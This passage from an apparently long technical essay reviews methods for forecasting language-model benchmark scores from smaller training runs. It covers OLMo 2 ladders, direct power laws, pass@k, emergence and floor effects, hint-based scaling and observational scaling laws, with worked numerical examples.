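These errors are percentages of the true score. If a model scored 60 per cent, an error of 16.9 per cent would be a miss of about ten percentage points. The forecasts for the first four tests in the table were within 2 percentage points of the true score for both models. The average error over all eight tests was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger.

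A good result in the last column can be partly luck. On Social IQa, both steps were off by more than 4 per cent, but the errors largely cancelled, whereas on ARC-Challenge they added up. The ladder predicted too high a loss on both ARC tests and therefore too low a score. Meta's forecast was also too low. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates, because a developer relying on one would expect a weaker model than the one it got.

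Forecasts tended to be worse on tests where a smaller model's results were noisy. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of their 1.3-billion-parameter model varied over its last ten checkpoints. This variation correlated at 0.82 with the error in the second step of the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model. A forecaster can measure it before the target run and put less trust in forecasts for the noisier tests.

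The best kind of loss to use varies by test and is harder to know in advance. When the team replaced task loss with ordinary loss on web text, the forecast error on ARC-Challenge fell from 16.9 to 1.4 per cent, but the error on HellaSwag rose from 1.4 to 4.5 per cent. The researchers could compare the two because they had the target models' real scores, which a forecaster would not have before a run. The team also used the same ladder to forecast a 32-billion-parameter model's scores and got larger errors, though the noisier tests were again harder to forecast.

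### How an error in loss becomes an error in points

The sigmoid can turn a small error in the predicted loss into a large error in the predicted score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sigmoid for a four-option test has a floor of 25 per cent, a height of 70 points, a midpoint at a loss of 0.80 and a steepness k of 20. The planned model will actually reach a loss of 0.80, so it will score 25 + 70/2, or 60 per cent.

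The forecaster predicts a loss of 0.82 instead. Then k(L − M) is 20 × 0.02, or 0.4, and e^0.4 is 1.49. The forecast score is 25 + 70/2.49, or 53.1 per cent. The error of 0.02 in loss therefore causes an error of 6.9 percentage points in accuracy.

The same error does much less damage at either end of the curve, as this table of illustrative numbers shows.

| True loss | True accuracy | Predicted loss | Forecast accuracy | Error |
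|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 26.3% | 1.02 | 25.8% | 0.4 points |
| 0.80 | 60.0% | 0.82 | 53.1% | 6.9 points |
| 0.60 | 93.7% | 0.62 | 93.1% | 0.6 points |

Near the midpoint, the error in accuracy is roughly k × H/4 times the error in loss. An error of 0.02 on a loss of 0.80 is 2.5 per cent, a fairly good result by the standards of the OLMo 2 ladder. With a gentler k of 10, it would cause an error of about 3.5 points in accuracy.

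The forecaster also has to estimate the sigmoid, often from small models that score barely above the floor. If the forecaster predicts a loss of 0.82 and also puts the midpoint at 0.78, the forecast falls to 46.7 per cent, 13.3 points too low. If the forecaster instead puts the midpoint at 0.82, the two errors cancel and the forecast is the correct 60 per cent.

A developer most needs the forecast on the steep part of the curve. There, a model goes from failing most of the questions to passing most of them, so a safety threshold based on the score could easily fall in that range.

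### Skipping the loss step

The best-known direct forecast is also about GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. It used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each problem, OpenAI estimated the pass rate, the share of attempts that produced a working function. It then averaged the logarithms of the pass rates and fitted a power law:

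−(average log pass rate) = A/C^a

C is training compute, and A and a are positive constants. OpenAI registered the predictions before training finished, using only information it had before training started.

The forecast worked well on a carefully chosen part of the test. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models had done on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The formula also can't be used on the problems where a new ability would show. It takes the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so every small model must solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts.

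The average log pass rate differs from the usual headline score, which is the ordinary average pass rate. If a model solves one problem in 90 per cent of attempts and another in 10 per cent, its ordinary average is 50 per cent. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30 per cent, because low pass rates pull down an average of logarithms much more. To recover the ordinary average from the forecast, one also has to know how pass rates vary between problems.

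*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives why such a formula might hold. A model has to get every token right to write a correct answer, so its chance of success is the product of the token probabilities. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the negative logarithm of the pass rate is the sum of the token losses. If each token's loss falls towards zero as a power law in model size, with the same exponent for every token, the sum follows a power law too.

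For example, if an answer has 100 tokens and each has a loss of 0.01, the total loss is 1 and the pass rate is e^−1, or 37 per cent. Halving the loss on each token raises the pass rate to 61 per cent. The derivation assumes that one way of writing the answer is far more probable than all the others. This is plausible for a short function but less so for an exploit, which an attacker can usually build in many ways.

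At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, extended the idea from pass rates on code to accuracy on twelve common benchmarks. Their formula is

−log(Q) = A/C^a

where Q is accuracy. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. With four options, for instance, 40 per cent becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20 per cent.

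Suppose a model scores 30 per cent and another with ten times the compute scores 50 per cent. The negative logarithms of these scores are 1.204 and 0.693, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.576. The formula then predicts 67 per cent for the next tenfold increase and 79 per cent for the one after that. Over a wide enough range of compute, the predicted scores form an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near the top. The formula needs only two fitted numbers for each benchmark, whereas the OLMo 2 forecast needs nine.

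Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, leaving out any that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance, and used it to predict scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On LBPP, a coding test, the error was 1.5 points, which was 13 per cent of the true value because scores were so low.

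The team also ran two-step forecasts on the same models. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while the two-step method missed by 4.7 points with a sigmoid and 4.4 with a straight line. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger misses to compounding errors, as in the sigmoid example, where the second step magnifies the first step's errors. They add that the two-step method often fit the small runs better but still extrapolated worse.

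This explanation is reasonable but may be incomplete. Averaged over the benchmarks, the two-step curves fitted the small runs slightly less well than the direct formula did, so part of their disadvantage may come from having the wrong shape.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the reverse. When they predicted accuracy from N and D in a single step, their average error was more than 30 points, against about 4 for two steps. The two teams used different training data and extrapolated over very different distances, a factor of 6.7 at most for the Apple team and about 80 to 200 for the OLMo 2 ladder, so their results don't establish which method a frontier developer should prefer. The direct formula has been shown to be accurate over a short distance, but to stay within a factor of 6.7, a developer would have to use 15 per cent of the target run's compute on the largest of its small runs alone.

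A direct forecast also depends on the training recipe. If the developer doubled the effectiveness of its compute, the model that scored 50 per cent in the earlier example would score about 56 per cent, but a formula based on raw compute would not predict the improvement. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on web text alone, with no dedicated code or mathematics, the models scored no better than chance on the code and mathematics tests, though the formula still described their scores on eight other tests. All the scores were for pretrained models without post-training.

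### Forecasting success over many attempts

An attacker who can check whether an exploit worked doesn't need it to work the first time, so researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@k also makes rare abilities easier to detect. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt would score close to zero on a test that allows one attempt per problem, but its chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63 per cent.

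Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested three formulas for pass@k. One predicts it from training compute:

−log(pass@k) = E + A/C^a

In the formula that uses compute, E, A and a all depend on k. A second formula replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, as in the loss formula. The third predicts pass@k from the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution, which is a known good answer to the problem.

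The study tested Pythia, a family of openly published models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. To check the formulas against known results, it predicted the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model's GSM8K results from models trained with less compute. With the compute formula, forecasts for one attempt or 100 attempts became reliable only once the fit included a model within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts required a model within a factor of about 30.

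Even then, forecasts for one attempt or a hundred were off by about 10 per cent of the negative log pass rate. If the true pass rate were 50 per cent, that error would put the forecast between 47 and 54 per cent. The other formulas were about as accurate overall, but the one relating reference solutions to pass rates stood out because Schaeffer and colleagues could estimate its constants from models trained with about 100,000 times less compute than the target.

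A developer could use the first two formulas before a training run. To use the third, it would first have to forecast the probability that the planned model will give to the reference solutions, which makes the method a two-step forecast again. The back-test may also have been slightly easier than a real forecast, because the researchers treated checkpoints from partway through training as models trained with less compute, and these could include early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model itself.

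The fitted constants also depend heavily on the training recipe. For a single attempt at a GSM8K problem, the fitted value of E was about 2. Taken literally, this means no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e^−2, or about 14 per cent. GPT-4 had already scored 92 per cent on GSM8K in 2023, with worked examples in the prompt and some of the test's practice problems in its training data. The 14 per cent ceiling may fairly describe scaled-up versions of Pythia, but it would have been far too low as a forecast for the field.

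Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a formula for pass@k, in which extra attempts help more as training compute grows. The formula needs no data from the target run. They estimated it from smaller runs and up to 32 attempts on HumanEval, and its predictions missed the held-out results by 2.8 points on average.

### When the run has already begun

NeuNeu, a neural network that forecasts the results of other neural networks, has one of the lowest published errors. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single curve fits every test, since some scores climb steadily while others level off or fall. They trained NeuNeu on the records of 144 openly published training runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. NeuNeu predicts a model's accuracy later in a run from the accuracy measured so far, the amount of compute between measurements, and the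 probabilities the model currently assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of text.

Across 66 tests, NeuNeu's mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which fit a sigmoid curve from loss to accuracy. But NeuNeu was given the first 20 per cent of every run it was tested on, so it doesn't produce a forecast before training. In the hypothetical 90-day run, the developer would get its forecast on day 18. By then the run would have used about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

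The comparison with the sigmoids is also hard to interpret, because each method had a big advantage. Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoids the true loss at every later point, while NeuNeu had the target's own early scores. The early scores seem to matter more, since a version of NeuNeu that had only those scores and no loss information achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement. The error is also an average over the remaining 80 per cent of the run, which includes points soon after the forecast begins.

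NeuNeu could still be useful for deciding whether to continue a run. It predicts a range as well as a single number, and the ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of outcomes contained 77.6 per cent. Given the first fifth of two runs, it correctly predicted which would end up better 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the sigmoids. The largest model it was tested on had 12 billion parameters, so we can't assume it would do this well on a frontier run.

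In May 2026, Patel, Reddy and colleagues published a different approach in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They have a model read an expert's written solution to a problem and check at each token how closely the model's predictions match the expert's text. One of their 80 proxy metrics is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most probable choices. Others take into account how uncertain the model was, or give extra weight to rare tokens. A model that can't solve a problem may still follow a good solution fairly well, and the proxies measure how well.

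Patel and colleagues used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining to predict its final accuracy after 1.4 million steps. Their forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 points across ten benchmarks, compared with 5.9 points for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. Their method also needs the target run to have started, though it used only the first 6 per cent of the run.

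The proxy forecast was much less accurate on some benchmarks than it was on average. It was the best of the three forecasts on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. On ARC-Easy it missed by 4.9 points, while the forecast from loss missed by 0.1. As with the choice between kinds of loss on the OLMo 2 ladder, a developer wouldn't know beforehand which method would be most accurate on a given test.

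The same team also tested a method that can be used before a run. They took models of 4 million to 90 million parameters that other researchers had trained on 25 datasets, and used a proxy metric to rank the datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each would perform. With about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute, they put more than 85 per cent of pairs of datasets in the right order. Ranking the datasets equally well by testing the small models directly took roughly 10,000 times as much compute. The method would help a developer choose training data, but it doesn't predict the finished model's score.

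The idea behind the proxies could suit dangerous-capability tests, because a small model could read a working attack written by a specialist long before it could carry one out. Patel and colleagues used proxies to rank 18 existing models on difficult science, mathematics and programming problems. But their score forecasts cover only simple multiple-choice tests, and they haven't tried the method on tasks where a model has to use tools over many steps, as in a realistic hacking test.

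## Why do forecasts hold on some tasks and break on others?

A method that forecasts one test well may be useless on another, even for the same models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had run on a range of language models the year before. They checked whether each test's scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of pretraining loss, since a line is easy to extend to a larger model. The scores did so on only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39 per cent.

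Forecasts failed on the other 28 tests for several reasons. Some scores had no trend, and others improved too noisily to extrapolate. Some fell as the models got better at predicting text, a pattern called inverse scaling, and others changed direction partway. On the remaining tests, scores stayed flat and then climbed steeply along an S-shaped curve, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling. This pattern is probably the most worrying for safety, because the flat part gives little sign of when the climb will start.

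### When the verdict depends on the experiment

To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure loss on a common text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on a sample of 100 programming languages, even though the test scores hadn't changed. Comparisons that measure loss on OpenAI's code could be just as sensitive to the choice of text.

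The format of the test matters too. Magnusson and colleagues ran ten of the same tests as Gadre and colleagues, using their own models. When Lourie and colleagues put both sets of models on one loss scale, three of the ten tests showed clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The two teams used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre's version of the test had fewer answer options.

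Magnusson's results showed no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend appeared in Gadre's results, which covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues left Social IQa out of their analysis because one version of the evaluation software listed the wrong answers as correct. Some of the irregularity in published scaling results therefore comes from how people ran the tests, and a careful developer could avoid it.

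### How wrong answers spoil the trend

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem that careful work doesn't remove. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' scores followed their training compute, and they repeated this at every stage of the calculation that turns a model's raw output into a mark.

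The calculation starts with the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is its loss with the sign reversed. The researchers convert this to a probability and divide it by the total probability of all the options, which gives the correct answer's share. If that share is the largest, the model gets the question right.

On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood's correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. Dividing by the total cut that share to 40 per cent, and marking each answer right or wrong lowered it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

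Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options makes the score harder to forecast, because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a small model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.020, and a larger model doubles this to 0.040. The larger model's score still depends on how the probabilities of the other three options changed.

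| | Small model | Larger model, case A | Larger model, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Wrong answer 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Wrong answer 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Wrong answer 3 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Correct answer's share | 50% | 67% | 40% |
| Mark | Right | Right | Wrong |

The loss improves by the same amount in both cases, and a forecaster could have predicted that improvement perfectly. But in case B the larger model gets a question wrong that the small model got right. This could easily happen in practice, because a model that learns that an answer about plants should probably mention sunlight will also give more probability to a wrong answer that mentions sunlight. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rose together as compute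 grew. But for any given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

They also argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test, because a shift between two wrong answers matters only if one of them is close to beating the right one. This may partly explain why the OLMo 2 ladder, which predicted accuracy from the loss on correct answers, did so badly on ARC-Challenge. It can't be the full explanation, because the direct forecast by Krajewski and colleagues had an average error of only 0.7 points on the same benchmark. Evidently, a test's total score can be predictable even when the results on many of its questions aren't.

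### Ten steps and a floor

A hacking exercise is open-ended and often has many steps, and a model may have to get all of them right. This produces a floor effect, the loss of information when all the small models score at or near zero, or at chance. If a model completes each step of a ten-step task with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^10. The table shows how this probability changes as p rises steadily. The last column assumes a test of 20 such tasks with one attempt at each.

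| Success per step | Steps completed before the first failure, on average | Success on the whole task | Chance of scoring zero on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.6% | 89% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.8% | 56% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 10.7% | 10% |
| 90% | 5.9 | 34.9% | Below 0.1% |

If a developer's three small models succeed at each step 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, there is about an even chance that all three will score exactly zero. The next two models, at 80 and 90 per cent per step, would be expected to score about 11 and 35 per cent. The ability would seem to appear suddenly to anyone looking only at the total scores, even though the per-step success rate rose by the same 10 points each time.

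In real tasks, one step may be far harder than the rest, and a model can often retry a failed step. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of completing each step of a ten-step task. If it gets a second try at every step, and the tries are independent, its chance per step rises to 91 per cent and its chance of completing the whole task rises from 2.8 to 39 per cent. So a small change in the test conditions may be enough to raise a model's score from near zero to a high one.

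A curve fitted to scores near zero can predict too high or too low. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which were close to zero on a set of competition mathematics problems. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100 per cent, but it scored 12 per cent. For another model family on a different test, the same kind of curve predicted a score 13 points too low.

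Researchers disagree about what these jumps mean. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023, Schaeffer and two co-authors replied that emergence might be a mirage. They argued that all-or-nothing scores jump while the underlying token probabilities improve smoothly (recounted in *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

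This reply is correct for the ten-step task, because p doesn't change suddenly. But the jump in the total still matters to someone planning safeguards, because an exploit that fails at the ninth step doesn't give the attacker access to the machine. The reply also may not cover every case. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored two benchmarks by the probability of the correct answer and still saw a flat stretch followed by a rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites tasks where jumps remain after a change of metric, such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols.

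### Finer scores and more attempts

If the total score hides progress, a developer can score smaller parts of the task. In the ten-step example, counting completed steps would give 1.0, 1.5 and 2.3 instead of three zeros. Extending that trend would warn the developer of the later rise.

However, partial credit helps a forecast only if it tracks progress toward completing the task. The 2025 survey gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets one digit wrong and would earn most of the credit under a measure that counts edits, even though it is off by 7,000. Similarly, a model might earn nine points out of ten on a cyberattack task by doing all the routine scanning and none of the exploitation. If exploitation is the hard step, the score is a poor guide to when the model will complete the whole attack.

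Probability scores have a similar weakness. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) argues that the probability of the correct option is the wrong measure for a multiple-choice test, because the test is meant to show whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. The paper also questions the Brier score, a smoother measure that sums the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options and each letter is correct equally often. A model that always gives A all the probability has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The second score is twice as good, though neither model has used the question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation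 with compute that the wrong answers had destroyed.

A developer can keep the real success criterion by running the task many times, but this is expensive. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing each step, it completes the ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts, so the developer would need roughly 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At those prices, 3,000 attempts would cost at least $9 million for a single task. A small model would be much cheaper to run but would tend to need more attempts.

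Models may also rank differently on success over many attempts than on success on the first. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that all scored between 1.7 and 3.0 per cent on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They ranked the models by average score and by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two rankings agreed at 0.62 for five attempts and only 0.05 for fifty. A developer forecasting from repeated attempts has to decide whether it cares about success on the first attempt or over many.

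### Fine-tuning the small models

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task to try to predict when scores on it would begin to rise. A pretrained model is normally given only a few worked examples in its prompt. When it is fine-tuned on hundreds or thousands of examples instead, weaker models begin to succeed, and more examples let still weaker models succeed. By measuring this shift for several amounts of data, researchers can estimate how strong a pretrained model must be to begin succeeding without fine-tuning.

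Their formula treats the score as flat until pretraining loss falls below a certain value, and as a straight line after that:

score = floor + slope × max(T − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, and T is the loss at which the ability appears. T depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

T = k × (log D)^a + c

The researchers estimate k, a and c from the fine-tuned models. They then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt and calculate T.

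They fitted this to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which scored at the floor, and checked it against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted T was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the stronger checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, it worked with models that had used 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of grammar judgements) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

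These are short distances. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that they fall far short of the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, though OpenAI was predicting performance on problems that its small models could already solve occasionally. The margin of 0.1 is also quite wide. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP, about the level of the weakest models that still worked on MMLU, would need roughly five times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. This is only a rough guide because the formula describes different training data. Many of the predictions were much closer than 0.1, but a forecast at the edge of the margin could be off by about as much compute as the gap it was meant to predict across.

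The team also tried to forecast performance on a harder task, a set of programming problems called APPS. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved 0.16 per cent of them. After fine-tuning all three public Llama 2 models on the task, the team predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The prediction can't be checked because no Llama 2 model of that size exists.

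Even a correct prediction of this kind gives only the point where the score starts to rise, not how fast it will rise afterwards. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to help less on agent tasks, where a model has to combine many skills, and a realistic cyberattack is such a task.

### Giving hints

van Adrichem and colleagues leave the small models alone and make the test easier by measured amounts. In one version, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution. In another, it includes the whole solution with some of the words blanked out. The hint level H runs from 0, the original test, to 1, the full solution. Small models that score nothing at H = 0 begin to score as H rises, and more hint has much the same effect as more training compute. In its simplest form, the relation is

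accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(aC + bH + c))

where C is the logarithm of compute. The researchers fit a, b and c to the small models at every hint level, then put in the large model's compute and set H to 0.

The best results came from a third version, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution helps to choose each token. This version was tested on Delphi, a publicly available series of models trained with increasing amounts of compute. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, it predicted the GSM8K score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 per cent. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models with up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

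The two versions that only change the prompt also did well. Averaging them beat the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons across five model families. The ordinary curve was a weak baseline, however, because it was fitted only to scores near zero. A two-step forecast based on task loss would have been a stronger one.

This is the most promising of the remedies so far, but it needs preparation. The average error of the version with a stronger model rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when there was only one training run at each level of compute, so a developer would have to train several copies of its small models. The developer would also need a verified solution to every problem and, for the best version, a stronger model that uses the same tokenizer. For exploit tests built from known flaws, somebody can write the solution, and a hint could replay the first steps of a successful attack and leave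 the model to finish it. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this kind of hint for agent tasks in general, but they haven't tried it, and they tested none of their methods on safety evaluations.

### Are test scores predictable or not?

Krajewski and colleagues presented their direct forecast as a challenge to the view, which they attributed to Lourie and colleagues, that test scores are too unreliable to predict. Their average error of 2 points does look hard to reconcile with the 39 per cent success rate Lourie and colleagues reported, but the two teams were asking rather different questions.

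The Apple team kept almost everything fixed, training its main set of models on a single mixture of 75 per cent web text, 15 per cent code and 10 per cent mathematics, with one architecture and one tuning procedure. Lourie and colleagues used other people's models, which had been trained on several collections of text. When the Apple team trained models on web text alone, their code and mathematics scores fell to chance. Hu and colleagues, a group that includes everyone on Lourie's team, later measured the effect of changing the recipe. They found that sigmoid curves that predict accuracy from loss had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of a familiar recipe.

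The two studies also defined success differently. Lourie and colleagues wanted a straight line, so they counted a test with an S-shaped curve as a failure, though the Apple formula can fit such a curve well. Krajewski and colleagues measured how many points their forecast missed by on larger models. A test can meet either standard and fail the other, because an irregular trend can still give a tolerable forecast for only slightly larger models, and a close fit can extrapolate badly.

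The studies differ most in which scores they kept. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs near chance because those results were too noisy. That is reasonable for testing whether scores follow a law once they have started to rise. But it removes the floor effect from the experiment, and a developer worried about a new ability may have only scores at the floor. Their choice of twelve popular benchmarks probably also helped. The 46 tests included parts of BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and Krajewski and colleagues concede that scores on such mixed tests can look step-like or change direction.

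The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues say that test results become predictable only above a compute threshold that varies by test, and only under a fixed data mixture. Lourie and colleagues limited their claim to "current practice" and allowed that better techniques might fix the problem. In their 2026 study of small models, they attributed part of the problem to poor tuning, which affects loss forecasts and therefore the test forecasts built on them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which comes from outside the dispute, likewise describes test forecasts as noisier than loss forecasts but often reliable in controlled conditions.

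A frontier developer controls its own training recipe, so 39 per cent is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary benchmark on which its small models already do fairly well. The developer can also check its forecasting method by withholding the result of its largest small run and predicting it from the rest. If all its small models fail a test, the Apple results give almost no reason to trust a forecast, and the check is worthless because a forecast of zero would pass it until scores jumped. There is also little evidence on hard tests in general. Patel and colleagues noted in May 2026 that nobody had tried the earlier forecasting methods on difficult reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

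A developer whose own models all score at chance can use stronger models trained by others. Every model in the Delphi ladder scored at chance on the test that its creator, Held, wanted to forecast. He still predicted the largest model's accuracy by working out the relation between loss and accuracy from other people's models.

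## Can published models stand in for smaller runs?

Held used other people's models only to relate loss to accuracy. An observational scaling law replaces the whole ladder of smaller runs with published models, so the forecaster can fit the law to those models' scores without training any.

Public models are hard to compare because they were trained with many different recipes. BLOOM and Qwen1.5-14B used similar amounts of training compute (3.9 × 10^23 and 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP), but BLOOM scored 31 per cent on MMLU and Qwen1.5-14B scored 69 per cent. A curve from compute to score that ran between them would fit both badly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed a way round this problem.

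### From eight scores to three numbers

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight standard tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. The models belong to 21 families, each a set of models trained with one recipe at different sizes. Llama 2, for instance, comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The hypothesis is that all the tests draw on a few underlying capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. Three equations express it:

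B(i,m) ≈ γ(i) · S(m)

S(m) ≈ θ(f) × log C(m) + ν(f)

σ⁻¹(E(m)) ≈ β · S(m) + α

The top equation describes the standard tests. B(i,m) is the error rate of model m on test i, S(m) is a short list of numbers that describes model m's capabilities, and γ(i) is a list of weights for test i. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.

The middle equation relates capabilities to training compute, C(m). Each model family, f, has its own slope, θ(f), and starting level, ν(f), which together describe the family's compute efficiency.

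The bottom equation converts a model's capabilities into E(m), its error rate on the task being forecast. The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family. σ⁻¹ is the inverse sigmoid, log(E/(1 − E)), so a steady rise in capability produces an S-shaped curve in the score. Ruan and colleagues fit the curve to accuracy, 1 − E, which only reverses the signs of β and α.

Ruan and colleagues find the capability numbers by principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models, then repeats the process on the remaining variation, with each new sum uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation across all the tests, and the first three together for about 97 per cent. They interpret the three components as general ability, reasoning (with most weight on mathematics and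 code) and programming.

Within each model family, the general component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. It kept rising across at least five orders of magnitude of compute, whereas MMLU is uninformative for weak models and HellaSwag for strong ones.

Applying the method to a new test requires only a few models. Ruan and colleagues fitted it with 12 well-chosen models instead of 47 and lost little accuracy, though choosing models at random worked much worse. An evaluator with a new hacking test could therefore run it on a dozen well-chosen public models and fit a curve to the results.

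### Tests on stronger models

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP), then predicted the scores of the 30 models trained with more.

The researchers tried this on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. On the arithmetic tasks, many models below the compute cutoff were already close to perfect, so the researchers lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its original value and removed GSM8K from the standard tests. With so many models, the apparent jumps turned into smooth but steep curves. Using models that did only slightly better than chance, the researchers could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply. Predictions based on training compute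 alone were much less accurate. On transliteration into phonetic symbols, one of the additional tasks, the forecast got the general pattern right but not the exact trend, possibly because none of the standard tests measures that skill well.

For agents, the team used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many steps. It held out the top tenth of the models on each (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard). Forecasts based on the weaker models were accurate, even though the held-out models scored more than 10 points higher. HumanEval had a large weight in both formulas, so skill at writing short Python functions was a good indicator of success as an agent. However, one or two held-out models per collection are very few to test a method on, and when the team held out a fifth of the AgentBench models instead, the forecasts were somewhat too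 low.

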